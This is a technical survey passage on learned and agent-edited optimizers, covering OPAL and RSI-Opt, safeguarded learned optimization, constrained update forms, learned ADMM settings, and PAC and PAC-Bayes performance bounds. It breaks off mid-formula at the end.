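Lion's formula stays the same throughout a run. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced OPAL, in which a coding agent changes the formula during training. OPAL is not a learned optimizer in the strict sense, because nobody fitted it to sample optimizees. The agent is a general-purpose language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the main experiments, and keeps no memory of earlier runs.

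The agent maintains `updater.py`, which computes every weight update, and `analysis.py`, which takes measurements the agent chooses, such as the size of each layer's gradients or the angle between successive gradients. At regular intervals, the agent reads these measurements and can edit either program before training continues.

In a training run for the image generator LightningDiT, the agent switched most of the weight matrices from AdamW to Muon at step 800. At step 3,200 it added a rule that lowered some learning rates when the gradient opposed its running average, then removed the rule at step 4,000. It later started the final learning-rate decay earlier than planned because progress had nearly stopped.

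| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Fixed recipe | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic language model, official recipe | Bits per sentence | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Amharic language model, tuned recipe | Bits per sentence | 80.89 | 80.73 |
| LightningDiT-XL/1 | FID with guidance | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| RAEv2-B, another image generator | FID | 3.39 | 3.19 |

In each row, OPAL started from the fixed recipe. For Amharic, the tuned recipe used 20 times the official learning rate and beat the OPAL run that started from the official recipe. An OPAL run that started from the tuned recipe improved on it by only 0.2%. For LightningDiT, the only baseline was the official AdamW recipe, so a fixed recipe with Muon might have achieved part of the gain.

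Bai and colleagues also trained a 162-million-parameter GPT on three new languages and with a quarter of the usual batch size. OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from a public leaderboard. Its gains were smaller on the leaderboard's own task, which has only 3,250 updates and a recipe that many people had already tuned.

The clearest example of adaptation came from training an image classifier on data that included four stretches of random images and labels. The first two stretches lowered its test accuracy by 50 and 66 points. The agent then wrote a filter that held back batches with unusually high loss. After some tuning, accuracy fell by 12 points in the third stretch and did not fall in the fourth. With fixed optimizers that used gradient clipping, accuracy fell by between 28 and 76 points in each stretch.

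Most of the experiments were single runs and a few had three, so a difference as small as the 0.2% on Amharic could be chance. Runs took 1.30 to 4.39 times as long as without an agent when training paused for each decision, and 1.01 to 1.14 times as long when training continued while the agent worked. In the second case, changes arrived late and some never took effect. About 100 decisions for LightningDiT cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the GPUs. The current version does not support training with a model's weights split across machines.

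### Carrying lessons from one run to the next

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) added a form of meta-training to this approach. A second agent reads the records of earlier runs and revises the first agent's instructions, a playbook of procedures and a library of optimizer code. Three tasks guide the revisions, and six others test whether the lessons transfer.

Lu and colleagues measured improvement over each task's fixed recipe in standard deviations of that recipe's results over five runs. With Opus 5.5, the playbook raised the average improvement on the three familiar tasks from 10.5 to 14.3. These numbers look large partly because the fixed recipes' results vary little between runs. For one image task, 10 standard deviations are about 2.4% of the loss.

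On the six new tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged −0.4 without the playbook, slightly worse than the fixed recipes, and 3.1 with it. Opus 5.5 improved on four of the six with the playbook, but its average fell. Further revisions increasingly fitted the three familiar tasks, much as the search for Lion had overfitted its small tasks.

### Why a changing rule escapes the usual proofs

A Lyapunov proof shows that each step lowers the same quantity. When the rule changes, that quantity usually changes too, and progress under one rule can be a setback under the next. Consider two rules for minimizing f(x, y) = ½(x² + y²):

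- Rule A moves (x, y) to (2y, 0) and always lowers x² + 5y² until it reaches the minimum.
- Rule B moves (x, y) to (0, 2x) and always lowers 5x² + y² until it reaches the minimum.

Either rule alone reaches the minimum at (0, 0) within two steps. Alternating them from (0, 1) gives (2, 0), (0, 4), (8, 0) and so on, with the error doubling at each step. The first step lowers rule A's quantity from 5 to 4 but raises rule B's from 1 to 20.

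Even a small edit to an update rule can require a new proof. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) changes Lion so that weight decay applies only when it does not oppose the main update, and its proof needs a different Lyapunov function. OPAL's agent may write any code, including a rule that increases the loss, so no convergence theorem can cover everything it might do. If the agent eventually stops changing the rule, a theorem about the last rule can apply to the rest of the run, but only if such a theorem exists and holds from any starting point.

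Proofs are possible when all the permitted rules share a suitable property. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates between Lion and Muon steps and has a convergence bound. Both steps move as far as possible against the averaged gradient within a fixed size limit, though they measure size differently. *An Abstract Lyapunov Control Optimizer* (2024) instead chooses each step size so that a known Lyapunov function falls. RSI-Opt has a much weaker check. It restores the previous code if a new update rule raises a software error, but a rule that runs without errors can still make the loss grow.

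## Learned optimizers made to converge by safeguards and constraints

Safeguards test each learned update on the problem being solved and use a hand-designed step instead if the update fails the test. Other designs restrict the learned part in advance so that the optimizer converges for any values of its trained parameters.

### Testing each update

*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) combines a learned optimizer with a fallback, a classical algorithm such as gradient descent or ISTA. Let T(x) be the point that one fallback step reaches from x. A point x is a solution exactly when T(x) = x, so the residual ‖x − T(x)‖ measures how far x is from meeting this condition. Computing the residual does not require knowing the solution. For gradient descent, it is the step size times the length of the gradient.

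The safeguard keeps a reference value μ, which starts as the residual at the starting point, and a constant a below 1 (0.99 in the experiments). Each iteration works as follows:

1. The learned optimizer proposes a new point y.
2. The safeguard computes the residual ‖y − T(y)‖.
3. If the residual is at most aμ, y becomes the new point. Otherwise the safeguard discards y and moves to T(x), one fallback step from the current point x.
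4. If the residual at the new point is at most aμ, the safeguard lowers μ.

Heaton and colleagues offer several rules for lowering μ. The strictest sets μ to the latest residual that passed. A more lenient rule uses a moving average, θ × residual + (1 − θ) × μ, which falls more slowly than the residuals. They include the lenient rules because a good learned optimizer may get worse for a few steps before reaching a better final result.

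The test adds little computation when y passes, since the next iteration usually needs the gradient at y anyway. If y fails, that gradient goes unused.

### A correct shortcut that the check rejects

The two step sizes learned earlier for curvatures 1 and 100 show what a strict check can cost. Take

f(x) = ½(x₁² + 100x₂²)

and start from (1, 1). Both orders of the two steps solve the problem exactly:

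| Steps | Objective at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, then 1 | 50.5 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1, then 0.01 | 50.5 | 490,050 | 0 |

Suppose a safeguard accepts only steps that lower the objective, and otherwise takes a gradient step of size 0.01. In the first order, 0.01 and then 1, it accepts both learned steps. In the reverse order, it rejects the step of size 1, takes the fallback step, and then accepts the learned step of size 0.01. That run ends at an objective of 0.48 instead of zero.

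On a problem with curvature 50, the same check is right to reject the large step. For f(x) = 25x² and a start at x = 1, the step of size 0.01 lowers the objective from 25 to 6.25. The step of size 1 would then raise it to about 15,006, and no later step in the schedule would reverse that increase. But the check measures only a steep rise in the objective, which looks much the same whether or not the next step will reverse it.

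The reversed shortcut also fails the residual test of Heaton and colleagues. With the same fallback, the residual at (1, 1) is about 1, and the step of size 1 would raise it to 99. Because μ starts at the initial residual, a learned first step must reduce the residual to pass, but later steps can raise it. If the run begins with the step of 0.01, the residual falls to 0.0099, while a moving average with θ = 0.25 lowers μ only to about 0.75. The next proposal could then raise the residual about 75-fold and still pass.

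### Why the safeguarded optimizer converges

The proof relies on the fact that, for convex problems, one step of the fallback never increases the distance to any solution. This holds for gradient descent (with a step size below 2/L), ISTA and many other classical algorithms. The proof then considers two cases.

If the safeguard accepts only finitely many learned updates, every step after the last accepted one is a fallback step. From then on, the run is the classical algorithm, which converges from any starting point.

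If the safeguard accepts infinitely many learned updates, μ tends to zero under each of the proposed rules, so the residuals of the accepted points do too. Heaton and colleagues assume that the residual grows without limit far from the origin. Points with small residuals therefore stay in a bounded region, where a small enough residual implies that a solution is near. The fallback steps between accepted updates cannot increase the distance to the solutions, so the whole run approaches the solution set.

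The assumption about distant points can fail, but adding a very small multiple of ‖x‖² to the objective usually restores it. The proof also assumes exact gradients and gives no convergence rate. With θ = 0.25 and a = 0.99, for instance, each point that passes is guaranteed to reduce μ by only 0.25%, so halving μ could take as many as 277 such points.

### Results on familiar and changed problems

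Heaton and colleagues tested the safeguard on four learned optimizers. One of them unrolls a form of ADMM, an algorithm that splits a problem into two easier parts. Each optimizer also faced problems from a different distribution:

| Learned optimizer | What changed after training | How often the safeguard acted |
|---|---|---|
| ALISTA for the Lasso | Non-zero entries rose from 10% to 20% and became larger | Only at steps 2, 7 and 12 |
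| LISTA-CP for removing image noise | Gaussian noise became salt-and-pepper noise | Intermittently after step 2 |
| Unrolled ADMM for sparse coding | Signals and noise became less sparse and larger | In about half of the cases at step 3, in none at step 7 |
| Projected gradient steps for nonnegative least squares | True values became larger | Never |

On problems from the training distribution, ALISTA, LISTA-CP and the least-squares method needed several orders of magnitude less computation than the corresponding conventional algorithms, such as ISTA, which is slower than FISTA. Without the safeguard, the optimizers in the first three rows diverged or became slower than the conventional algorithm on the changed problems. With the safeguard, they converged, even though it replaced only some of their steps.

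The least-squares method didn't need the safeguard. It learned a matrix for each step while the measurement matrix A stayed fixed. A learned matrix close to the pseudo-inverse of A nearly solves the problem for any measurements, which may explain why larger values caused no trouble.

*A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (2022) bases the decision on the loss instead of a residual. It proves convergence for smooth losses that are strictly or strongly convex. Its experiments also include neural networks, whose losses generally do not meet these conditions.

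### The form of a convergent update

Designs without a test have to build convergence into the update rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Constituting Mathematical Structures for Learning to Optimize*, worked backwards and asked what form an update must have if it does converge. For a smooth convex function f, let d(k) be the learned step at iteration k, computed from x(k) and the gradient there. They assume that d(k) changes smoothly with its inputs, that every run converges to a minimizer, and that the step taken at a minimizer tends to zero. Then

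d(k) = P(k) ∇f(x(k)) + b(k)

where the matrices P(k) stay bounded and the vectors b(k) tend to zero.

The formula follows from comparing the step at x(k) with the step at the minimizer x*, where the gradient is zero. The difference in gradients contributes a matrix times ∇f(x(k)), which is the first term. The difference in points contributes a matrix times x(k) − x*, which goes to zero as the run converges and so belongs in b(k).

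On its own, this theorem restricts very little. The steps of any convergent run shrink to zero, so setting P(k) = 0 and b(k) = d(k) always satisfies the formula. The formula also doesn't guarantee convergence. At curvature 100, P = 1 and b = 0 give gradient descent with step size 1, which multiplies the error by −99 at every step.

The useful restriction is a design choice that the theorem suggested. When Liu and colleagues trained an optimizer with both terms, b(k) became small within ten iterations but did not have to reach zero. Results were better with b(k) fixed at zero, so their final design, L2O-PA, uses an LSTM only to choose a positive step size and a momentum factor for each coordinate. If the objective has a nonsmooth part, such as the Lasso penalty, L2O-PA handles that part exactly, as ISTA does with soft-thresholding.

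L2O-PA was trained on 32,000 random problems, and each Lasso problem had a new matrix A. When the test problems came from natural images, L2O-PA still converged to machine precision, while the 2016 LSTM optimizer and RNNprop had trouble getting within 1% of the optimal value. On logistic regression with a sparsity penalty, L2O-PA needed almost 100 times fewer iterations than FISTA on random data, and more than 10 times fewer on real data. These ratios compare iteration counts, and each L2O-PA iteration includes running an LSTM for every coordinate.

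The results show that the structure helps out of distribution. However, Fahy and colleagues point out that the learned update is not provably convergent, and Liu and colleagues themselves say that the form alone cannot ensure convergence.

### Learned terms of limited size

A simple way to guarantee convergence on smooth functions is to keep the learned part of each step smaller than the gradient. Fahy and colleagues tested such a design, which Banert and colleagues had proposed:

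x(t+1) = x(t) − (1/L)(∇f(x(t)) + Δ(t)), with ‖Δ(t)‖ < 0.9 ‖∇f(x(t))‖

If the gradient of f changes at a rate of at most L, each step lowers f by at least 0.095‖∇f(x(t))‖²/L, whatever the network outputs. But the limit on Δ also rules out the reversed shortcut, because with L = 100, a step of size 1 would require Δ to be 99 times the gradient.

A limit on the learned terms over the whole run is less restrictive. Martin, in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees*, summarizes a 2024 result with Furieri about updates of the form

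x(t+1) = x(t) − η∇f(x(t)) + v(t)

where η is below 1/L and v(t) is the learned term. The only condition on v is that its total energy, the sum of ‖v(t)‖² over all steps, is finite. The function may be nonconvex, as long as it is smooth and bounded below. A standard smoothness argument gives

f(x(t+1)) ≤ f(x(t)) − (η/2)‖∇f(x(t))‖² + ‖v(t)‖²/(2η)

The learned term can therefore raise f by only a limited total amount. Since f is bounded below, the sum of the squared gradient lengths is finite, so the gradients tend to zero. If f is nonconvex, this doesn't guarantee that the run approaches a minimum.

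This form includes the reversed shortcut. With η = 0.005, the two learned terms have a total energy of about 12,350, and v is zero after that. The condition allows the rise to 490,050 because it applies to the sum over the run, not to each step.

The form includes every update rule whose steps and gradients both have finite total energy. If such a rule takes the step u(t), setting v(t) = u(t) + η∇f(x(t)) reproduces it exactly, and this v also has finite energy. Martin calls such rules convergent. This definition excludes runs whose gradients shrink as slowly as 1/√t.

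In practice, one component sets the size of v(t), and a network that reads the current point, gradient and loss can set the direction of v(t). The first component has finite energy for any parameters, so ordinary training needs no extra constraint. After meta-training on an MNIST classifier with tanh units, the optimizer also worked on networks with sigmoid and ReLU units in runs of 300 steps. The 2016 LSTM optimizer had failed after a similar change.

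### Keeping a linear rate

Finite energy ensures convergence but says nothing about speed. Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, start from a baseline algorithm with linear convergence and add a learned term v(t) that must itself shrink exponentially. Suppose each baseline step multiplies the distance to the solution set by at most γ, and ‖v(t)‖ is at most Cγᵗ. If e(t) is the distance after t steps, then

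e(t+1) ≤ γe(t) + Cγᵗ, and therefore e(t) ≤ γᵗ(e(0) + Ct/γ)

The learned term leaves the exponential rate γ unchanged but multiplies the bound by a factor that grows with t. This factor can matter in short runs. With γ = 0.9, e(0) = 1 and C = 1, the bound on the distance after 50 steps is 0.005 for the baseline and 0.29 with a learned term.

The converse also holds if the baseline is Lipschitz continuous, which means that nearby points stay close after a step. In that case, every algorithm that converges at rate γ over the whole problem class, up to a polynomial factor, equals the baseline plus an exponentially shrinking term. The theorem excludes only algorithms whose steps do not shrink at the same rate, such as one that jumps forever between different solutions.

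The result applies to gradient descent on smooth functions whose negative gradient always points sufficiently toward the nearest solution. This class includes all smooth, strongly convex functions and some nonconvex ones. The result also applies to projected gradient descent on strongly convex problems with linear constraints. In that case, the learned term must also keep each point within the constraints, so an extra procedure corrects the network's output.

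Nesterov's method is harder to extend because its distance to the solution can rise temporarily. Martin and colleagues allow a learned term only at every Nth step. If the method's bound after t steps is pγᵗ, with a constant p above 1, adding learned terms worsens the rate from γ to at most p^(1/N) γ. For curvatures from 1 to 100, γ is about 0.949. If p is 10, keeping the rate below 0.968 allows a learned term only once every 117 steps. Allowing one every 48 steps raises the bound on the rate to about 0.996, which is slower than the rate of about 0.980 for plain gradient descent with its best constant step. A strong worst-case guarantee for an accelerated method therefore permits few learned terms.

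### Greedy learning of preconditioners

Fahy and colleagues obtain convergence through the training procedure. Their update is a version of heavy ball:

x(t+1) = x(t) − G(t)∇f(x(t)) + H(t)(x(t) − x(t−1))

G(t) and H(t) are learned matrices called preconditioners. Training sets them one iteration at a time. It finds the G(0) and H(0) that minimize the average objective after one step, takes that step on every training problem, and repeats the process from the new points for G(1) and H(1). Memory use does not grow with the number of iterations, and nobody has to choose an unroll length in advance. When the objectives are convex and the matrices depend linearly on their parameters, each stage of training is a convex problem.

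A learned optimizer converges on its training problems if each step lowers the average objective at least as much as a gradient step of size 1/L would, where L is the largest curvature bound among those problems. Training can ensure this by starting from that gradient step and accepting only improvements. The proof doesn't require the objectives to be convex or the preconditioners to be symmetric.

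Greedy training can find a fast sequence of steps only if every step lowers the average training objective. On ½(x₁² + 100x₂²), starting from (1, 1) with one step size per iteration and no momentum, greedy training chooses step sizes of 0.0100 and then 0.990, which reduce the objective to 0.0048. It would never find the same steps in reverse order, because taking the larger step first would raise the objective.

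To cover new problems, the theorem requires a penalty that keeps the learned optimizer's parameters near those of gradient descent and doesn't fade during training. The parameters then approach those of gradient descent, and after enough training iterations, the optimizer converges on every smooth function with a minimizer and a curvature bound below 2L. The gradients tend to zero, and the smallest squared gradient norm so far shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. Convergence is linear if the function also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the remaining loss by a multiple of the squared gradient norm.

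Fahy and colleagues found that optimizers usually perform best without this penalty. In CT reconstruction, an unpenalized version with convolutions as preconditioners reached a relative error of 10⁻⁷ in about 20 iterations. Nesterov's method and L-BFGS, a strong classical method that estimates curvature from past gradients, each needed about 90. After 33 hours of training, the learned version was also faster in running time. But on image deblurring, an unpenalized version with a separate step size and momentum factor for each pixel converged on the 25 training images and diverged on test images.

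A penalized deblurring optimizer met the theorem's condition only after 287 training iterations. Stopping training after 10 iterations gave better results on ordinary test images, but that version failed when the researchers made the objective's smoothing term five times as strong. The 287-iteration version still converged.

### Learning inside ADMM and alternating minimization

Many classical solvers have settings that users can change without losing convergence. ADMM minimizes the sum of two convex functions whose variables are linked by linear equations. It updates one variable, then the other, and then a set of multipliers that push the two toward satisfying the equations. One such setting in ADMM is a relaxation parameter between 0 and 2, which controls how far each iteration moves. Values above 1 go further than the ordinary update.

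In *Learning Over-Relaxation Policies for ADMM with Convergence Guarantees*, Lin, Goulart and Furieri (2026) trained a small network to choose the relaxation parameter in OSQP, an ADMM solver for quadratic objectives with linear constraints. OSQP normally keeps it at 1.6. Changing the relaxation parameter takes almost no computation, whereas changing the penalty on violated equations can force the solver to factorize a large matrix again.

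Their theorem allows both settings to vary, even separately for each constraint, as long as they stay within fixed bounds and the sum of their relative changes is finite. Under these conditions, the violation of the equations tends to zero and the objective tends to its optimum. The researchers kept the sum finite for the relaxation parameter by freezing it after 500 iterations. Many runs finish before then, so the condition never limits the network in those runs.

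With a fixed penalty, the network reduced the number of iterations by 15 to 18%. The table shows mean running times in seconds, including the time for the network. The last row is a control task in which only the starting state changes between problems. The learned version uses one relaxation value for all constraints. For the adaptive penalty, the table shows the learned version that needed the fewest iterations.

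| Problems | Fixed penalty: OSQP | Fixed penalty: learned | Adaptive penalty: OSQP | Adaptive penalty: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.803 | **0.653** | 0.808 | 0.662 |
| Portfolio | 1.981 | 1.721 | 1.645 | **1.468** |
| Lasso | 1.972 | **1.667** | 3.644 | 3.847 |
| Support vector machine | 6.715 | **6.000** | 7.959 | 7.949 |
| Control | 7.350 | 6.043 | **1.518** | 1.551 |
| Control, new starting states | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.169 | **0.168** |

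Compared with the faster version of OSQP in each row, learning saved 11 to 19% on the first four kinds of problem and practically nothing on the two control tasks. On those two tasks, OSQP's hand-designed rule for adapting the penalty helped far more than the network did.

*Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* gives the learned part a larger role. It treats convex problems with two groups of variables, x and z, joined by a quadratic term. The classical method minimizes over x with z fixed, then over z with x fixed, and each of these subproblems usually needs its own iterative solver. The learned version replaces both solvers with neural networks. If Δ(k) is the total amount by which the two networks miss the best objective values in iteration k, the gap to the optimum after K iterations is at most

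ρᴷΦ + ((1 + α)/α) [ ρᴷ⁻¹Δ(1) + ρᴷ⁻²Δ(2) + … + Δ(K) ]

Φ depends on the starting point, α is a positive constant chosen for the analysis, and ρ is a rate below 1. The proof assumes that the objective grows at least quadratically away from the solutions, with a constant μ. For μ = 1 and α = 0.2, ρ is about 0.65. In a run of ten iterations, an error in the last iteration then has a weight of 6, compared with 0.13 for an error in the first.

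The gap tends to zero only if the networks' errors do, and nothing guarantees that they will. If the errors stay below 0.001 but don't shrink further, the bound in this example levels off at about 0.017. On matrix completion and low-dose CT, the networks were 5 to 13 times as fast as the classical baseline at equal accuracy. Briefly training all the networks together afterwards raised the speedup to as much as 30 times.

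### Problem classes and gradient noise

The theorems differ in the problems they cover and in what they prove about them:

| Design | Problems covered | Errors allowed | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual safeguard | Convex | None | Distance to the solutions, without a rate |
| L2O-PA | Convex | None | No guarantee |
| Learned term with finite energy | Smooth, possibly nonconvex | None | Gradients |
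| Exponentially shrinking term | Classes with a linearly convergent baseline | None | Distance to the solutions, at a linear rate |
| Greedy preconditioners with penalty | Smooth, with curvature below 2L | None | Gradients, at a rate of 1/t for the smallest square |
| Learned relaxation in ADMM | Convex | None; subproblems solved exactly | Constraint violation and objective, without a rate |
| Learned alternating minimization | Convex, with quadratic growth | Errors in the subproblems | Objective, only if the errors vanish |

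None of these results covers the gradient noise from training a neural network on small batches of data. In the finite-energy design, one could try to count the noise as part of v(t), but noise with variance σ² at every step adds η²σ² to the expected energy each time, so the total grows without limit and the proof fails. With a safeguard, a noisy residual could lead to rejecting a good update or accepting a bad one. Heaton and colleagues leave this case to future work.

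### Does such a proof show any gain?

A proof that holds for any parameters also holds for random, untrained ones, so it cannot show that learning helped. For example, if a safeguard rejects every proposal, the optimizer makes the same progress as its fallback but uses extra computation to test the proposals.

The reply is that the proof limits the harm that learning can do on any problem in the class, while training improves average performance on the task distribution. The completeness results of Martin and Martin and colleagues strengthen this reply because they show that the constraint excludes no algorithm with the required kind of convergence, so the best such algorithm for the task distribution is still available. Like the capacity theorems for LISTA, these results don't establish whether training finds the best algorithm.

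Measuring the gain requires experiments or statistical bounds, and *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* notes that most learned optimizers have no such bounds. A convergence proof can help in deriving them. Martin and colleagues point out that when no run can diverge, the usual measures of an optimizer's performance stay bounded, as many statistical bounds require.

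The reply is weaker for proofs that concern only the limit, because such guarantees are easy to get. Fahy and colleagues observe that anyone can run a learned optimizer for a fixed number of steps and then switch to gradient descent, which restores the standard convergence rates. For example, five gradient steps with step size 0.01 are enough to cancel the 24.5-fold growth in error that the two learned steps cause at curvature 50. The combined method converges on every quadratic with curvatures between 1 and 100, but a user who can run only two steps gains nothing from the switch.

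## Guarantees estimated from sample problems

A test on sample problems can measure what training gained, which a convergence proof cannot do if it also holds for untrained parameters. The simplest test runs an optimizer with fixed parameters for a set number of steps on each of 1,000 new problems, drawn at random from the task distribution, and counts how often the optimizer misses a chosen tolerance. If the optimizer's true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% at about p = 0.003. An optimizer that solves all 1,000 problems therefore has a failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

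Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of quantities between 0 and 1, gives a much weaker result from the same data:

√( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1000) ) ≈ 3.9%

The margin from Hoeffding's inequality is the same whether the optimizer failed on none of the sample problems or half of them, and it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Reducing the margin to 0.3% would take about 166,000 problems.

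Both calculations apply to Adam, an LSTM or a program written by an AI agent, because they don't depend on how the optimizer works. They also don't require the problems to be convex or smooth.

### Why the problems must be new

An optimizer that had stored the answers to its 1,000 training problems would solve them all and might fail on every other problem. Choosing the best of many parameter settings can also make an optimizer look more reliable than it is, though less severely. Suppose a designer tries 100,000 settings, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Each setting has only a 0.004% chance of solving all 1,000 problems, but if the settings fail independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 99%. The designer would choose that setting and wrongly conclude that it fails less than 0.3% of the time.

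One remedy is to make the bound hold for all M settings at once by giving each an equal share of the 5% error probability. If the chosen setting has no failures on the sample problems, its failure rate is then below about ln(M/0.05)/1000. For 100,000 settings this is 1.4%, only about five times the bound for a single setting.

The result also applies only to problems from the distribution that supplied the samples. In the earlier one-variable example, the learned step size of 0.8 converges for every curvature between 1 and 1.5 but diverges at curvature 9. Distributionally robust bounds allow a limited change of distribution but need further assumptions.

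### How many samples it takes to choose a step size

Gupta and Roughgarden (2017), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, applied this kind of reasoning to gradient descent. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability over the sample, the chosen algorithm is close to the best one available. They judge a step size by the average number of steps gradient descent needs to make the gradient small, and pick the one with the lowest average on the sample problems.

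With a finite list of K step sizes and at most H steps per run, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of problems needed to estimate every average to within ε steps, with error probability δ:

N = H² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

For 100 step sizes, runs of at most 100 steps, ε = 5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,660 problems. The chosen step size then needs at most 10 more steps on average than the best one on the list. Doubling the list adds only about 140 problems.

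A continuous range of step sizes is harder to handle because two runs with slightly different step sizes can move apart exponentially over H steps. The list therefore needs exponentially many values to represent the whole range. The logarithm of that number is proportional to H, which adds a third factor of H to the formula. Gupta and Roughgarden prove that on the order of H³/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to come within 1 + ε steps of the best average. The extra 1 arises because moving to the nearest listed value can change the number of steps by one.

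Their theorem assumes that every permitted step size makes at least a fixed amount of progress on every problem at every step. This excludes step sizes that are faster on most problems but diverge on a few. The number of samples required also becomes impractical for long runs. For example, with H = 1,000 and ε = 10, H³/ε² is ten million. In *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, Sambharya and Stellato observe that earlier guarantees of this kind mostly describe how fast a bound shrinks with more samples, and that the bounds themselves tend to be loose.

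### A PAC-Bayes bound, term by term

Counting candidates does not work directly for an optimizer with thousands of continuous parameters. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count with a comparison of two probability distributions over parameter settings. Sucker and Ochs (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, derived a bound of this type for optimizers. With probability at least 1 − ε over the training problems,

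average true loss ≤ average training loss + [ D(Q‖P) + ln(K/ε) ] / λ + λB / (2N)

The terms have the following meanings:

- P is the prior, a distribution over parameter settings chosen without looking at the N training problems. It may come from a separate set of problems.
- Q is the posterior, the distribution that training produces. Both averages are over settings drawn from Q, and the bound holds for every Q at once.
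- D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. It measures how far training has moved from the prior.
- ε is the permitted probability that the sample is misleading, so a smaller ε means more confidence and a larger bound.
- λ is a positive number chosen from a list of K values. A large λ reduces the divergence penalty but increases the last term.
- B is the mean squared loss at the starting point, multiplied by a factor that grows when some runs fail to converge.

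The divergence generalizes the earlier count of settings. If P gives equal weight to 100,000 settings and Q puts all its weight on one, D(Q‖P) is ln(100,000), or about 11.5. If Q spreads its weight over many settings that all work, the divergence is smaller.

With the best λ, the last two terms add up to a penalty of √( 2B [D(Q‖P) + ln(K/ε)] / N ). If all starting losses are 1, every run converges, the divergence is 5, K is 100, ε is 0.05 and N is 1,000, the penalty is about 0.16. An optimizer that reduces the loss to a millionth of its starting value therefore gets a guarantee of only about 0.16, almost all of which is the penalty.

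Training can minimize the bound directly. For a given λ, an explicit formula gives the best Q by multiplying each setting's prior weight by an exponential factor that favors a low training loss and a high probability of convergence. Training then needs to search only over λ, a single number.

### Giving up certain convergence for speed

Sucker and Ochs first required convergence on every problem. They trained the step size of gradient descent on quadratics that all had the same smallest and largest curvatures, μ and L. As the runs grew from 5 to 135 steps, the posterior over step sizes concentrated near 2/(L + μ), the constant step size with the best worst-case rate. Training could gain little because the method had to converge on every problem.

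*Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) uses a thought experiment to show how a weaker guarantee can allow faster optimization on most problems. Suppose 99% of problems have curvature 1 and 1% have curvature 100. A step size of 0.01 solves the rare problems in one step but needs 459 steps to remove 99% of the error on the common ones. A step size of 1 solves the common problems in one step but diverges on the rare ones. A statistical guarantee can allow this 1% failure rate, but a worst-case guarantee cannot. A safeguard that switched from 1 to 0.01 if the loss rose after the first step would do better than either step size alone.

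To permit such choices, Sucker and Ochs average the loss only over problems on which the optimizer converges, meaning that it ends with a lower loss than it started with. If p is the probability of convergence, the factor in B is the average of 1/p². Halving p from 1 to 0.5 therefore doubles the penalty in the earlier example, from 0.16 to 0.32. Even with this penalty, training may still choose an optimizer that is very fast on a few problems and diverges on the rest, so they build the prior only from settings whose convergence probability exceeds a level chosen by the user. The posterior can change the weights of these settings but cannot add others, so its settings also exceed that level.

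They tested the method on heavy ball, running 50 steps on quadratics in 50 unknowns with varying curvature ranges. The baseline used the settings with the best worst-case rate. Requiring convergence on only 90% of problems made the learned version much faster, but lowering the requirement to 70%, 50% or 30% brought no further gain. On separate test sets, the optimizers converged more often than required, so the training procedure was more conservative than necessary.

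Sucker, Fadili and Ochs estimate the convergence probability from sample problems. They test each setting until the estimate is precise enough, then accept or reject the setting. In a two-dimensional trial, this procedure wrongly accepted some settings near the boundary. They leave analyzing these errors to future work, so the guaranteed probability is less certain than the theorem alone suggests.

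### Training more flexible optimizers against the bound

Sucker and colleagues extended the approach to optimizers containing neural networks. They first train the optimizer to imitate a standard method, which keeps its early steps from diverging. Ordinary training then finds a good parameter setting, and random sampling around that setting produces the prior. A new set of problems determines the posterior.

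Their training loss adds up the ratios of each loss to the one before it. This gives equal weight to progress at every stage, unlike the usual sum of losses. The disadvantage is that when the lowest possible loss is above zero, the ratio approaches 1 even for an optimizer that has found the solution.

Training also varies the length of each run at random, which helped the optimizers keep working beyond the number of steps used in training. Backpropagating through one step at a time was enough in most cases.

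The table compares the learned optimizers with hand-designed ones. The last column compares the bound on the learned optimizer's average loss with the baseline's performance after the same number of steps.

| Problem | Baseline | Observed result | What the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratics with 200 unknowns | Heavy ball | Loss lower by orders of magnitude | Better than the baseline |
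| Deblurring images of 46,750 pixels | Nesterov's method | Close to the reference loss after 5 steps, but often unable to reach high accuracy | Better than the baseline |
| Lasso | FISTA | After 100 steps, about the loss that FISTA reaches after 5,000 | Better than the baseline |
| Training a small neural network | Adam, best of 100 step sizes | Reached the noise level in about 25 steps, while Adam had not after 200 | About as good as the baseline |

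The first three baselines used settings from worst-case theory, while Adam's step size was tuned for the problems in the test. The guarantee was weakest against Adam, although the learned optimizer clearly did better in practice. On the quadratics, a few unstable runs raised the mean loss far above the median, so a bound on the mean described the typical run poorly.

### Convergence to a stationary point with high probability

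These bounds concern the loss after a fixed number of steps. Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, wanted a guarantee about the limit, without safeguards or restrictions on the update. Nobody can observe convergence directly, because any finite number of steps is compatible with later divergence. They therefore estimate how often a run satisfies conditions that together imply convergence:

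- Each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared step length.
- The gradient at each new point is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the step that led there.
- The points stay within a bounded region.

A known theorem shows that such a run converges to a stationary point if the loss is continuous where it is finite and satisfies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a condition on its shape that most functions used in practice meet. The loss may be nonconvex and have kinks. A PAC-Bayes bound then limits how often new problems violate the conditions. When λ is small compared with N, it is approximately

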